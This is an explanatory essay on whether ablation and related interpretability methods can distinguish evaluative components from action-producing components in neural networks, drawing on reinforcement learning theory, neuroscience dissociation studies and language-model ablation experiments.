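# Whether ablation can separate evaluating from acting in a neural network

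## What it means for part of a network to evaluate or to act

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a chess position or a paragraph of text, into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the numbers used in these steps, adjusting them little by little until the outputs improve. An engineer can therefore list every number in a finished network without knowing what any part of it is for. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to find out. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes it as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour.

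Ablation is one of the field's basic tools, and neuroscientists used it on brains long before anyone tried it on software. Researchers replace the output of one part of the network with a value that carries no information about the current input, then measure what changes to help show what that part does.

Ablation works best when the job being studied is easy to name, but evaluating and acting are harder. A chess program estimates who is winning and also picks a move. A language model may carry an internal estimate that its answer is going wrong, and it also produces the next word. Whether ablation can tell a part that evaluates from a part that acts depends partly on what those words mean inside a network, and partly on mathematics that links the two jobs more closely than one might expect.

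### The parts of a network

A neuron in an artificial network computes one number by taking a weighted sum of its inputs and passing the result through a simple function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. A layer is a group of neurons that work on the same input at the same stage, and each layer's output is the next layer's input.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described transformers in terms that are still in use. A transformer alternates between attention layers and ordinary layers of neurons. An attention layer contains several attention heads, which run in parallel, and each head moves information from the vectors of some tokens into the vector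 of another. The ordinary layers work on each token separately. Each layer adds its result to the vector instead of overwriting it. The running total, called the residual stream, is the token's starting vector plus everything that earlier layers have added.

Information in the residual stream stays there until a later layer cancels it, so layer 30 can directly use a quantity that layer 5 computed. Elhage and colleagues point out that halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers that write to the stream outnumber its dimensions by about a hundred to one. Training need not reserve one neuron or one dimension for each quantity. An estimate of how well things are going may instead lie along a direction, which is a particular mixture of many dimensions. "Component" therefore means anything an experimenter can intervene on here: a neuron, a head, a layer, a connection or a direction.

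*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) divides a language model into a backbone, which produces a hidden vector from the text so far, and a final unembedding matrix, which converts that vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

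### Policies, values and critics

The vocabulary of evaluation comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. At each step the agent is in some state, takes an action and receives a reward, which is a single number. Its policy, π(a|s), gives the probability of each action a in state s. A language model is a policy in which the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

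Value is a forecast of future reward, as distinct from the reward an agent receives now. The value function V(s) is the total future reward the agent can expect from state s if it follows its policy, usually with later rewards counting for less. The action value Q(s,a) is the same forecast if the agent takes action a first. In chess, the only reward may come at the end of the game, but a position on move twenty already has a value. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026), which looks for individual neurons that predict value, applies the idea to written reasoning. It defines the value of a partial solution as the probability that the model, continuing from there, will end with a correct answer.

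Many reinforcement learning systems train an actor, which is the policy, alongside a critic, which predicts value and so helps to correct the actor. The critic may be a separate network or only a value head, an extra output layer on the network that also produces the policy. Developers train a reward model, by contrast, on human preferences to score responses, and then use the scores to train another model. The reward model commonly has the same backbone as a language model but outputs a single number instead of token scores.

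### Two roles and three uses

A component has an evaluative role if it encodes a quantity representing how good, bad, harmful or likely to succeed something is, and other parts of the system use that quantity. It has an action-producing role if it helps determine which output the network chooses or how the network produces that output, whatever the evaluation was. One component can have both roles.

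The condition about use matters because a network's activations can contain information that the network doesn't use. Researchers can often train a probe, a small model that estimates some property from a network's activations, to predict success quite well. But a thermometer taped to an engine also tracks how hard the engine is running, and removing it wouldn't slow the car. Similarly, removing the information a probe relies on may not change what the network does.

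To separate the two roles, an experimenter needs to measure both the evaluation, such as a score or a forecast, and the action, such as the choice made. The experimenter then needs one intervention that changes the first measurement but not the second, and another, elsewhere in the network, that does the reverse. Either result alone is weak evidence. For example, if damage ruins a program's play but spares its forecast of who will win, forecasting may simply be the easier task.

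A system can use an evaluation in different ways, and damage can disrupt one use without affecting the others. The system may report the evaluation, as when a chess program displays the odds of winning. It may use the evaluation to choose an action, by comparing the options and taking the best. Or it may learn from the evaluation, by comparing the predicted outcome with the actual one and adjusting for next time.

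*Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice* (Miller, Botvinick and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment on rats that separated the use of value in learning from its use in choice. A rat first chose between two ports. Its choice opened one of two further ports, the likelier one with 80% probability, and there it received water with a probability of either 80% or 20%, which flipped without warning. The rat chose at the first stage but learned at the second, where it had no choice to make, so the experimenters could look separately for the values used in each. They recorded 477 units (single neurons or small clusters) in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region of the frontal lobe long associated with value. Activity followed the expected value of the second-stage ports, and only weakly that of the ports the rat was choosing between. They then briefly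 silenced the region in other rats. A computational model of the task reproduced the resulting behaviour when they disrupted value's role in learning, but not when they disrupted its role in choice. The inference that silencing impaired learning rather than choice depends on the model being a fair description of what rats do, though it did fit better than the alternatives Miller and colleagues tried.

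Developers usually freeze a language model's weights before releasing it. If part of the network produced evaluations used only for learning, ablating that part after the weights are frozen will not change the model's behaviour, even if those evaluations shaped all of that behaviour during training.

When a language model writes that it is 70% sure, that report is itself a sequence of chosen tokens, produced through the same unembedding matrix as the rest of its output. Damage near the output can therefore garble the report while leaving the evaluation intact in earlier layers.

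### Why value and choice may not come apart

Even perfect tools would not guarantee a separation. There is one idealised case where the relation between value and choice can be worked out exactly. Suppose an agent maximises its reward plus a bonus for keeping its policy spread out over several actions. The bonus is the policy's entropy multiplied by a temperature τ, and designers often add it to stop an agent from settling too early on a poor habit. Nachum, Norouzi and colleagues (2017), in *Bridging the Gap Between Value and Policy Based Reinforcement Learning*, show that the best policy under this objective satisfies

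log π(a|s) = (Q(s,a) − V(s))/τ, where V(s) = τ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/τ)

and the sum runs over the available actions. Q and V here include the entropy bonus, which is why the literature calls them "soft" values and the policy soft-optimal.

Suppose two actions have Q = 2 and Q = 1, and τ = 1. Their exponentials are 7.39 and 2.72, which add up to 10.11, and the logarithm of that sum is V = 2.31. The policy picks the first action with probability 0.73 and the second with probability 0.27. Adding 3 to both action values raises V to 5.31, so the agent's prospects are much better. But each difference Q − V stays the same, and so do the probabilities.

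Setting both action values to 1.5 removes the difference between them, and the policy becomes 0.5 and 0.5. The policy has to change because the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities equals the difference in action values divided by τ. So in the soft-optimal case, an ablation could in principle disrupt only the overall level of value, which could ruin a forecast but leave behaviour unchanged. It could not remove the relative values of the actions without changing the choice, and to someone who measures only choices, this would look the same as damage to the machinery of action.

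The level in one state does affect the choice made one step earlier, because the value of an action is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. Suppose an agent looks ahead at two doors, finds them equally good and opens each half the time. If the value of the room behind the left door rises by 3, with τ = 1 and no discounting, the agent will open the left door 95% of the time, but its choices inside the room will not change.

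Nachum and colleagues used the identity to build an algorithm in which one model supplies both the action probabilities and the values, so that the actor "can serve as its own critic". Which output of such a network evaluates and which acts is not a good question, since the same numbers are used for both.

It is less clear how much of this carries over to language models. *Direct Value Optimization* (2025) restates a result of Rafailov and colleagues that a language model can be seen as an optimal soft Q-function "under some reward". But any policy that gives every action some probability is optimal under some reward, so this result alone does not show that a model's token probabilities track anything a person would call good. A model that has learned only to predict text, for example, will give high probability to a common mistake. Xu and colleagues also start from this result, but they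 offer it as motivation, not as proof. They then look for the chance of ending with a correct answer, which is not the soft V of the formula.

The identity also does not determine how a network is organized internally. A network could compute an action value for each option in one place and convert the values into probabilities in another. Ablating the second place would then disrupt the choice but leave the values readable. Or the network could map states directly to probabilities and contain no action values.

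### Whether choosing needs a value at all

Neuroscientists have a long-running dispute over which of these two designs describes the brain, and much of it concerns the orbitofrontal cortex.

The case for explicit value starts with the need to compare options that differ in many ways at once, which a single scale makes possible. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice*, a modelling paper from 2026, sets out the current version, in which monkeys have separate groups of neurons for the value of each option on offer, the value of the chosen option, and which option was chosen. On this account, the first group would provide the inputs to a comparison, and its response to an option would stay the same whatever the alternatives are.

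There is also causal evidence. In *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022) offered monkeys two juices one after the other and passed a very weak current (5 to 15 microamps) through the orbitofrontal cortex during one of the offers. The monkeys' choices became more erratic when the current came during the second offer, when they could first compare the two juices, but not when it came during the first. The exchange rate between the juices did not shift noticeably in either case, and response times did not change, so they conclude that the current disrupted the comparison but spared both the values and the movement. A separation of roles requires this kind of selective effect. However, the exchange rate is itself estimated from the monkeys' choices, so the experiment had no measure of value independent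 of behaviour.

Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, think the problem is general. Anything that influences choice, including attention, arousal and the plan to move, will correlate with value, so a neuron that correlates with value may be doing something else. They think most recordings show responses that depend on the alternatives, which suggests that the neurons signal a preference after the comparison rather than provide an input to it. They propose a stricter test, in which a novel pair of stimuli worth 0.1 ml of juice each should produce the same response as one stimulus worth 0.2 ml. They accept that the brain can calculate values when it has to, but deny that it normally does. They point to rules of thumb, such as comparing options on one attribute at a time, that predict many human choices without using an overall value.

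Their other alternative is that animals learn policies directly. Suppose four actions yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. An actor that learns from a critic's errors may end with weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0. It always takes a best action, but nobody could recover the amounts of juice from its weights. This is consistent with the soft-optimal identity, which depends on an entropy bonus that this actor lacks. With τ = 1 and the drops as action values, the soft-optimal policy is about 0.05, 0.15, 0.40 and 0.40, and the gaps in value can be recovered from these probabilities. As τ approaches zero, the agent needs to get only the top of the ranking right. How much information about value a policy contains therefore depends on how it was trained, as well as on how good it is.

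Evidence from people gives the sceptics some support. Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, reanalysed seven datasets with 594 participants who learned the correct response to each picture from feedback. When there were few pictures, people avoided repeating their mistakes. With six pictures, they mostly stopped doing so, and late in learning some groups repeated old errors more often than new ones, which a standard value learner should not do. The best-fitting model combined a fast working memory, which uses feedback, with a slow habit process that strengthens whatever response the person made, right or wrong. The habit process performs at chance on its own, but when paired with working memory it learns a policy resembling a value learner's.

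Experiments that inactivate the orbitofrontal cortex should help decide the matter, but their results so far conflict. Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018), in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, silenced the middle part of the region in rats and found choices between goods unaffected, as they had earlier found for the outer part. The same silencing disrupted a different task in the same rats, so the method was working. In *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, however, inactivation disrupted choice, and the animals fell back on habits such as licking the same side. The experiments differ in species, task and the exact tissue silenced, and any of these differences could explain the conflict.

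Fox and Loewenstein (2025), in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, accept much of the criticism of value but argue that learning a policy directly does not eliminate it. The standard rule for such learning, the policy gradient, raises or lowers the probability of each action in proportion to its action value. In the simplest algorithms, the estimate of that value is just the total reward that followed the action, which the algorithm uses once and discards. Such an agent therefore needs a value to learn, though not to act. Fox and Loewenstein add that the agent is the whole learning algorithm, not just the policy network. An experimenter who has only the trained network may thus be searching it for an evaluator that existed only in the training code.

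## How a component is ablated and what each method measures

An experimenter can ablate part of a trained network while it runs, without changing its weights. Suppose a chess network outputs move probabilities and a forecast of who will win, and the experimenter suspects that one attention head carries the forecast. The network processes a position as usual until it reaches that head, where a few lines of extra code replace the head's output with another value. The later layers then run on the altered residual stream, and the experimenter compares both outputs with those of a normal run. Because a head may matter only in endgames, the experimenter repeats the comparison over many positions and averages the results.

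Researchers often test every attention head in turn. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes one such test of the 144 heads in the language model BERT, most of which contributed very little.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, write the effect of an ablation as

Δ = P(M with A set to a) − P(M)

where M is the network, A is the component, a is the replacement value and P is a measure of performance averaged over inputs. For P they use the loss relative to the full network's own predictions. A large Δ then means that the network has moved far from its normal behaviour, whether or not that behaviour was correct.

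P is the readout, and the choice of P determines which effects of the ablation are measured. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, 2024) uses the KL divergence, which compares the whole distribution over next tokens before and after the ablation. Other researchers compare the scores of only two tokens, such as a right and a wrong name, and so miss changes to every other token. In the chess case, the experimenter needs two values of Δ, one for the forecast and one for the moves.

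### Choosing the replacement value

Li and Janson point out that even a replacement that carries no information about the current input can do harm in two ways. In deletion, the network loses what the component contributed about this input. In spoofing, the replacement itself does harm, because it may make later layers respond as if to a different input or may conflict with what the other components supply. Only the harm from deletion shows what the component did, but Δ includes both.

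**Zero ablation** sets a = 0. Every component adds its output to the residual stream, so this is the same as removing the component from the network, as García-Carrasco and colleagues note. But training adjusted the other components with this one in place. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, a 2026 paper that itself uses zero ablation, acknowledges that zero is an arbitrary value and need not be neutral. Bhargav and Gu (2024), in *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers*, illustrate this with Neel Nanda's example of a head that adds about 100 to the residual stream whatever the input.

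For example, suppose a chess network scores a position by adding this component's output to a contribution from the rest of the network and subtracting 100. A positive score means White is ahead.

| Position | Component | Rest of network | Normal score | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 4 | 3 | −96 | 4 |
| 2 | 100 | −3 | −3 | −103 | −3 |
| 3 | 101 | 2 | 3 | −98 | 2 |

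The component's output averages 100 and differs by only a point or two between positions, so replacing it with that average changes no score by more than one point. Zero ablation shifts the scores by 100 points on average, and makes White appear to be losing everywhere, because it removes a constant that the rest of the network depends on. An experimenter who saw only this large effect could easily conclude, wrongly, that the network evaluates positions in this component.

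**Mean ablation** sets a to the component's average output over a reference set of inputs. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into a mean and a deviation that depends on the input. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. Bhargav and Gu applied mean ablation to the middle layer of heads in a three-layer transformer they had trained to continue number sequences. The mean squared error rose from 0.0001 to 0.0002, and they concluded that the heads' outputs hardly depended on the input. That conclusion is reasonable given the small absolute increase, although the error doubled.

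The mean can be a poor substitute too. If a neuron outputs +1 in won positions and −1 in lost ones, its mean is near zero, a value it may never take. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) found a neuron whose outputs have two separate peaks, neither at zero. They propose peak ablation, which replaces a neuron's output with its most common value.

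The reference set also matters, because an average taken only over won positions still carries the information that the position is won. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), a study of grammar in language models, deliberately used the average over grammatical sentences. This tests the effect of setting a unit to its usual value for a correct sentence, which is not quite the same as removing its information about correctness.

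**Resample ablation** sets a to the component's output on another input, chosen at random. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) argues that zeros and means can take the network too far from any state that actually occurs, whereas a resampled value is at least one the component has produced. But the resampled value also carries information about the other input, so a network processing a lost position may receive the component's output from a won one.

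In the example above, the average squared change in the score is 0.67 under mean ablation, which is the variance of the component's output. It is 1.33 under resampling, exactly twice as much, because the difference between two independent draws has twice the variance of a single draw. It is 10,000.67 under zero ablation.

**Optimal ablation**, Li and Janson's own proposal, uses the constant that does the least damage:

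a* = argmin over a of E[L(M with A set to a, M)]

where L is the loss relative to the normal output. They start from the mean and improve the constant by gradient descent. No replacement that ignores the input can have a lower expected loss. Drawing the replacement at random amounts to averaging over many constants, and an average cannot be lower than its lowest member. So whatever another method reports above the optimal figure must be spoofing.

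The excess was large in a test on GPT-2 small, an early language model, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". For the median component, the optimal Δ was 33.0% of the mean-ablation Δ, 17.7% of the resampling Δ and 11.1% of the zero-ablation Δ. Nearly nine-tenths of the zero-ablation Δ therefore did not reflect lost information.

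Optimal ablation makes it harder to separate evaluating from acting, because the best constant depends on which output is measured. A constant tuned to preserve the chess network's moves may still damage its forecast, and part of the resulting contrast would come from the tuning. One safeguard is to find a constant for each output and measure both outputs under each constant.

Weaker ablation methods can still be reasonable choices. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers in which most weights are zero, then looked for the few parts needed for simple Python tasks. They froze everything else at its mean, which they acknowledge is a less demanding test than resampling. They argue that unnatural states should hurt performance much more often than help it, so the test is unlikely to make a circuit look better than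 it is. They also ablated only the circuit, leaving the rest of the network intact, and performance collapsed.

### Removing a direction

To ablate a direction instead of a head or neuron, the experimenter uses projection. If h is the activation vector and d is a unit vector along the direction, the new vector is

h' = h − (h·d)d

The dot product h·d measures how far h extends along d, and the formula subtracts that multiple of d from h. For example, if h = (3, 1) and d = (0.6, 0.8), then h·d = 2.6 and h' = (1.44, −1.08), which has no component along d but is otherwise the same as h.

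Projecting a unit direction d out of an activation h is zero ablation of a single coordinate, h·d. If h·d is always close to 100, the projection removes that constant along with the information, as zero ablation does. Mean ablation adds back m, the mean of h·d, giving h' = h − (h·d)d + md.

A later layer can write along d again after the projection. To prevent this, researchers can apply the projection at every layer or edit the weights. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) describes the weight edit, which projects d out of the matrices that write to the residual stream. Each matrix W becomes W − d(dᵀW), whose output has no component along d.

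### Patching between chosen inputs

Zero, mean and optimal ablation remove everything that a component carries about the input, whereas activation patching changes only the information that differs between two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate patching with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt with one saved activation copied in. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, that activation carries information about which landmark the prompt names. Both prompts are English sentences about a location, so patching does not detect components that process only those shared features.

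There are two forms, depending on the direction of copying. Call the prompt that produces the behaviour clean and its altered partner corrupted.

*Noising* copies a corrupted activation into the clean run. If this breaks the behaviour, the behaviour depended on the clean value of that activation. *Denoising* copies a clean activation into the corrupted run. If this restores the behaviour, that activation was sufficient to restore it, given the rest of the corrupted run.

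Noising and denoising can give sharply different results, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with two small circuits. In the first, the output needs both A and B, so noising either one breaks the behaviour, but denoising only one does nothing because the other is still corrupted. In the second, A or B alone is enough, so denoising either one restores the behaviour, while noising only one has no effect. An experimenter who only noised components one at a time would conclude that neither component in the second circuit mattered. Real models have this kind of redundancy, and they also show self-repair, in which later components make up for part of what an ablated one contributed.

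Denoising can also overstate the role of a late component, because restoring its output bypasses the earlier components that normally produce that output. In the chess network, patching the last layer before the moves would restore the right move but would not show that this layer had evaluated anything.

The choice of prompts limits what patching can find. In one of Gao and colleagues' Python tasks, both prompts in a pair contained the same variable name, so patching between them missed the part of the circuit that copies the name. The task depends on this part, and mean ablation did find it.

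Ordinary patching also affects everything downstream of the component. **Path patching** changes only what one chosen later component receives from the patched component. Heimersheim and Nanda use it to tell whether component A affects the output only through component B, or affects it directly while B takes A's output as input and strengthens or cancels the signal.

Path patching is probably the most useful of these tools for separating evaluation from action. Suppose a head sends its estimate both to the layers that produce the forecast and to those that choose the move. Ablating the head would disturb both outputs. By patching only the head's connections to the move-choosing layers, an experimenter can leave the forecast unchanged and see whether the choice changes. A change would be direct evidence that the network uses the estimate to choose its move, which a probe cannot provide.

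### Steering, and ablations that steer by accident

Steering adds a direction d to a model's activations h, whereas ablation removes one. The steered activations are h' = h + αd, where α sets the strength. An experimenter might add a "this is going well" direction and see whether the model stops checking its work. If it does, this shows that the direction can influence behaviour, but not that the model relies on it in normal running, which is what ablation tests.

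The difference between the two is less clean than their definitions suggest. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place both on one scale. They take pairs of statements that differ only in being true or false. If a neuron's activation is a(x) on one statement and a(x') on its partner, setting the neuron to v gives a dose of

λ = 2(m − v)/(a(x') − a(x))

where m is the midpoint of the two activations. A dose of +1 leaves the neuron as it was, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives it the partner's value. Anything below −1 overshoots the partner, as strong steering does.

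Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on the false one, so m = 4. Zero ablation on the true statement gives λ = 2(4 − 0)/(2 − 6) = −2, which moves the activation well past its value on the false statement. On the false statement it gives λ = +2, which moves the activation further below m. The experimenter meant to delete the neuron's information, but for both statements later layers now receive an activation further in the false direction than a false statement normally produces. If the model then answers "false" to everything, the experimenter could easily misread this as a loss of judgement.

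Ahmad and colleagues studied neurons that carry just over half of the true-or-false verdict in each of four language models. With both zero and mean ablation of these neurons, the dose varied between pairs of statements. Mean ablation was roughly neutral on average, but its dose could be large when a pair's two activations were close together, because the dose formula divides by the difference between them.

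### States that never occur in normal running

Every method described so far can leave later layers with a combination of activations that they never receive otherwise. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show how easily this happens in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a network's normal states all lie within a circle of radius 1, with (1, 0) and (0, 1) on its edge. Copying the first coordinate of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from the centre, even though each coordinate is normal on its own. Grant and colleagues prove that patching coordinates will eventually produce such a state for nearly any shape of distribution except a box aligned with the axes. They also measured unnatural states in language models under three common intervention methods.

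Such a state is sometimes harmless. If W is the next layer's weight matrix and the unnatural part of the change is a vector v with Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh and the layer's result is the same. It becomes a problem when the change activates a pathway that is normally inactive. The output may then change as the experimenter predicted, but through a mechanism the network does not ordinarily use. For example, patching a supposed value signal could alter a chess network's moves even if that signal normally has no effect on which move the network chooses.

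Researchers disagree about how often this happens. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) recounts that Makelov and colleagues showed that patching can succeed through a dormant pathway, and that Wu and colleagues questioned how common such cases are in practice. Grant and colleagues add that the harm depends on the claim. An unnatural state does not undermine the claim that changing a direction *can* change behaviour, but it is a serious objection to the claim that behaviour normally changes that way.

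### How much the choice of method matters

Pochinkov and colleagues compared methods by ablating randomly chosen attention neurons in four models. Ablating half of the attention neurons in Mistral 7B reduced its next-token accuracy from 60.1% to 51.3% with peak ablation, 49.7% with mean ablation and 48.0% with zero ablation. Resampling reduced accuracy to between 17.9% and 27.0%. The resampled values came from random characters, random tokens or generated text, so some of that drop may reflect the choice of source. In a vision model, zero, mean and peak ablation gave nearly the same results.

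Zero and mean ablation also gave similar results in two other studies. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) identified five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that matter for school mathematics problems. Setting the heads to zero reduced performance by 40.6%, and setting them to the mean reduced it by 36.3%, a difference well within the variation between runs. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) ablated weights instead of activations and found almost no difference between using zero and using the overall mean of a weight matrix, because that mean is close to zero.

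The grammar study helps to explain when zero ablation and mean ablation give different results. It correlated the performance drops under the two methods. The correlation was between 0.988 and 0.999 in five models, but 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2. In the five models with high correlations, the units' average activations were almost exactly zero, so the two methods inserted nearly the same value. GPT-2's averages were often far from zero, as in the example of the component that adds 100.

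Much of the evidence for large differences between methods, including Li and Janson's figures, comes from GPT-2 and may exaggerate the problem for other models. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), also using GPT-2, tried to find the backup heads that take over when a main head fails. It first ranked heads by the effect of ablating each one alone. The chance that this ranking placed a true backup above another head was 0.603 with zero ablation and 0.753 with mean ablation, where 0.5 would be guessing. The paper's own method, which measures how a head's importance changes once others are ablated, scored at least 0.941 with every replacement value tried, which suggests that the design of the experiment can matter more than the choice of value.

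### Controls for any ablation

The damage from an ablation means little without knowing how much damage an arbitrary ablation of the same size would do. The simplest control is to ablate the same number of random components. In the Llama experiment, ablating five random heads lowered mathematics performance by 6.0% on average, against roughly 40% for the chosen five. The standard deviation for the random heads was 5.8%, so a single random draw could have given a misleading comparison. The gap was much smaller in the grammar study, where mean ablation lowered accuracy by an average of 7.88% for the selected units and 5.82% for random units. Most of that damage was therefore not specific to the selected units. The random components should also match the selected ones in layer and type, since some parts of a network are more fragile than others.

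A fair control for ablating a direction adds a random vector as long as the change the ablation made. The usual control, projecting out a random direction, can change the activations far less than the real ablation does. In a space of n dimensions, a random direction captures on average only 1/n of a vector's squared length, so with 4,096 dimensions, removing one typically moves the activations by about 1.6% of their length. Removing a direction that holds 5% of the squared length moves them by 22%, about fourteen times as far.

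Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, applied this idea to image classifiers, using 50,000 test images. For each block of the network, they computed the change that mean ablation makes to the residual stream, then shuffled its entries. The shuffled change has the same length and enters at the same place, but no longer matches what the block computed. In the smallest MambaVision model, ablating a block lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average, and the shuffled change lowered it by almost exactly as much. Pooled over blocks, the difference lay between −0.044 and +0.016 points. In another model, DeiT-Small, the real ablation lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the shuffled one, so the test can detect a block whose content matters. MambaVision's result is partly due to the small effect of ablating its blocks,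 which leaves little room for a difference.

Components chosen with a probe need a further control. A probe is likely to select active components that vary a lot between inputs, and ablating these may do more harm than ablating random ones, whatever property the probe was trained on. The experimenter can train a second probe on something unrelated, such as whether a chess position comes from the opening, and use it to choose the same number of components to ablate. If the moves get worse by the same amount, the first set's link with winning does not explain the damage. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends a similar control for patching, which is to copy in unrelated states and see whether they have the same effect.

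Each control needs to be measured on both outputs, because a meaningless disturbance may affect one much more than the other. Kousar and Zia found something similar in MambaVision, where the real and shuffled changes had practically the same effect on the correct class's rank among the 1,000 options but slightly different effects on the probability the network gave it. Measuring only the probability would have shown an effect specific to the block's content, even though that content made almost no difference to which class ranked first.

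## What can be inferred when damage impairs one function and spares another

If ablating one attention head makes a chess network's forecasts of the winner much worse, and no control ablation of the same size does, then the network needs that head for normal forecasting, at least in the positions tested and with the replacement value used. But the head might only carry information about whose turn it is, which any reliable forecast depends on, rather than evaluate the position.

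Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried this kind of inference on a machine that engineers understand completely. They ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall on a simulation of the MOS 6502, a processor from early home computers and game consoles. Then they removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Of the 3,510 transistors, 1,565 could be removed individually without stopping any game, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped some games but not others.

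Some transistors mattered to only one game, so a person who knew nothing about processors might conclude that the chip contains a "Donkey Kong transistor". Jonas and Kording call this conclusion "grossly misleading". The transistors make up simple circuits, such as adders, that any program can use, and the result would probably not carry over to a fourth game. The lesions did show that the games depend on different transistors, but no part of the chip is specialized for running Donkey Kong.

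Jonas and Kording think the lesions could have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single arithmetic operation. Playing good chess is probably more like running Donkey Kong than like doing addition, because it draws on many operations at once. A fall in playing strength therefore gives little indication of which operation the ablation removed.

### Why one task can fail before another

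In a single dissociation, damage impairs one function and spares another. This rules out that the damage impaired everything, but little else. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010), a philosopher's account of inferences from dissociations, cites an early warning from the psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber. In 1955 Teuber considered damage to the temporal lobes that leaves people worse at telling things apart by sight but not by touch. He warned that the region might serve both senses, with sight merely the more vulnerable. Davies also cites Tim Shallice's example of a patient who can read common words but not rare ones, from which nobody would conclude that the brain has a separate system for rare words.

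Artificial networks show how such differences in vulnerability arise. In *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, Bullinaria (2005) trained a small network on regular items, which followed a shared rule, and irregular items, which did not. During training, the weight changes for regular items reinforced one another, while those for irregular items partly cancelled out. The network therefore learned the regular items sooner, and its outputs for them were further from the threshold between a right and a wrong answer. When Bullinaria removed connections at random, its outputs for irregular items crossed that threshold first, although no part of the network was reserved for either kind.

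A damaged chess network could still forecast who will win after it has stopped choosing good moves. Counting the pieces gives a rough idea of who is winning, and many parts of the network may carry that information, but the best move can depend on a single square.

### Two components and two readouts

In a double dissociation, one lesion impairs the first function and spares the second, and a lesion elsewhere does the reverse. Differences in difficulty alone can't easily explain this, because each task would have to be harder than the other. The invented scores below give forecasting and choice of move as percentages of intact performance, with guessing set at zero.

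| | Forecast | Choice of move |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing ablated | 100 | 100 |
| Component A ablated | 10 | 95 |
| Component B ablated | 95 | 15 |

The natural reading is that A evaluates and B acts. The next set of scores, also invented, looks similar.

| | Forecast | Choice of move |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing ablated | 100 | 100 |
| Component C ablated | 10 | 50 |
| Component D ablated | 95 | 70 |

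Ablating C harms the forecast more than the moves, and ablating D does the reverse, but this pattern can arise without a separate evaluator and actor. Suppose C and D both contribute to one shared resource, such as the network's record of where the pieces are. Ablating D removes 30% of it, and ablating C removes 50%. If the choice of move worsens in proportion to the loss, while the forecast barely worsens until about 40% is gone and then collapses, these two damage curves would produce every number in the table.

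Ablating C impairs both readouts more than ablating D does, as one would expect if ablating C simply does more damage. In the first table, ablating A impairs the forecast more than ablating B does, but ablating B impairs the moves more. Davies, following Shallice, treats this crossover as the crucial test, more important than whether the spared scores fall within the normal range.

*A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* gives a short proof that a crossover excludes a single shared resource. Suppose that neither score ever falls when more of the resource is left. If the forecast is worse after ablating A than after ablating B, then ablating A must have left less of the resource. But if the moves are also better after ablating A, it must have left more, which is a contradiction.

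The proof covers only the case of a single resource. Davies describes a system with two modules that both contribute to both tasks. If one task depends more on the first module and the other task depends more on the second, partial damage to each module can produce a crossover, even though neither module is dedicated to one task. In an artificial network, an experimenter can test for this by ablating a component completely. If the forecast survives the total loss of B, it does not need B. However, a head may be only a small part of a larger system, so removing the whole head can still damage that system only partially.

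A double dissociation can also occur in a system with no modules. Shallice's example, which Davies repeats, is a pair of patients with blind spots in different parts of the visual field. One sees well at 9 degrees from the centre but not at 15, and the other sees well at 15 but not at 9. The cells responsible do the same work at different places. Similarly, two heads in a chess network might do the same job for different parts of the board.

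### When the evaluation feeds the action

In the first table, ablating A ruins the forecast but barely changes the moves. A's evaluation therefore can't have much influence on which move the network chooses, because otherwise the moves would get worse too. A very clean double dissociation is thus evidence against the idea that the evaluation guides the choice.

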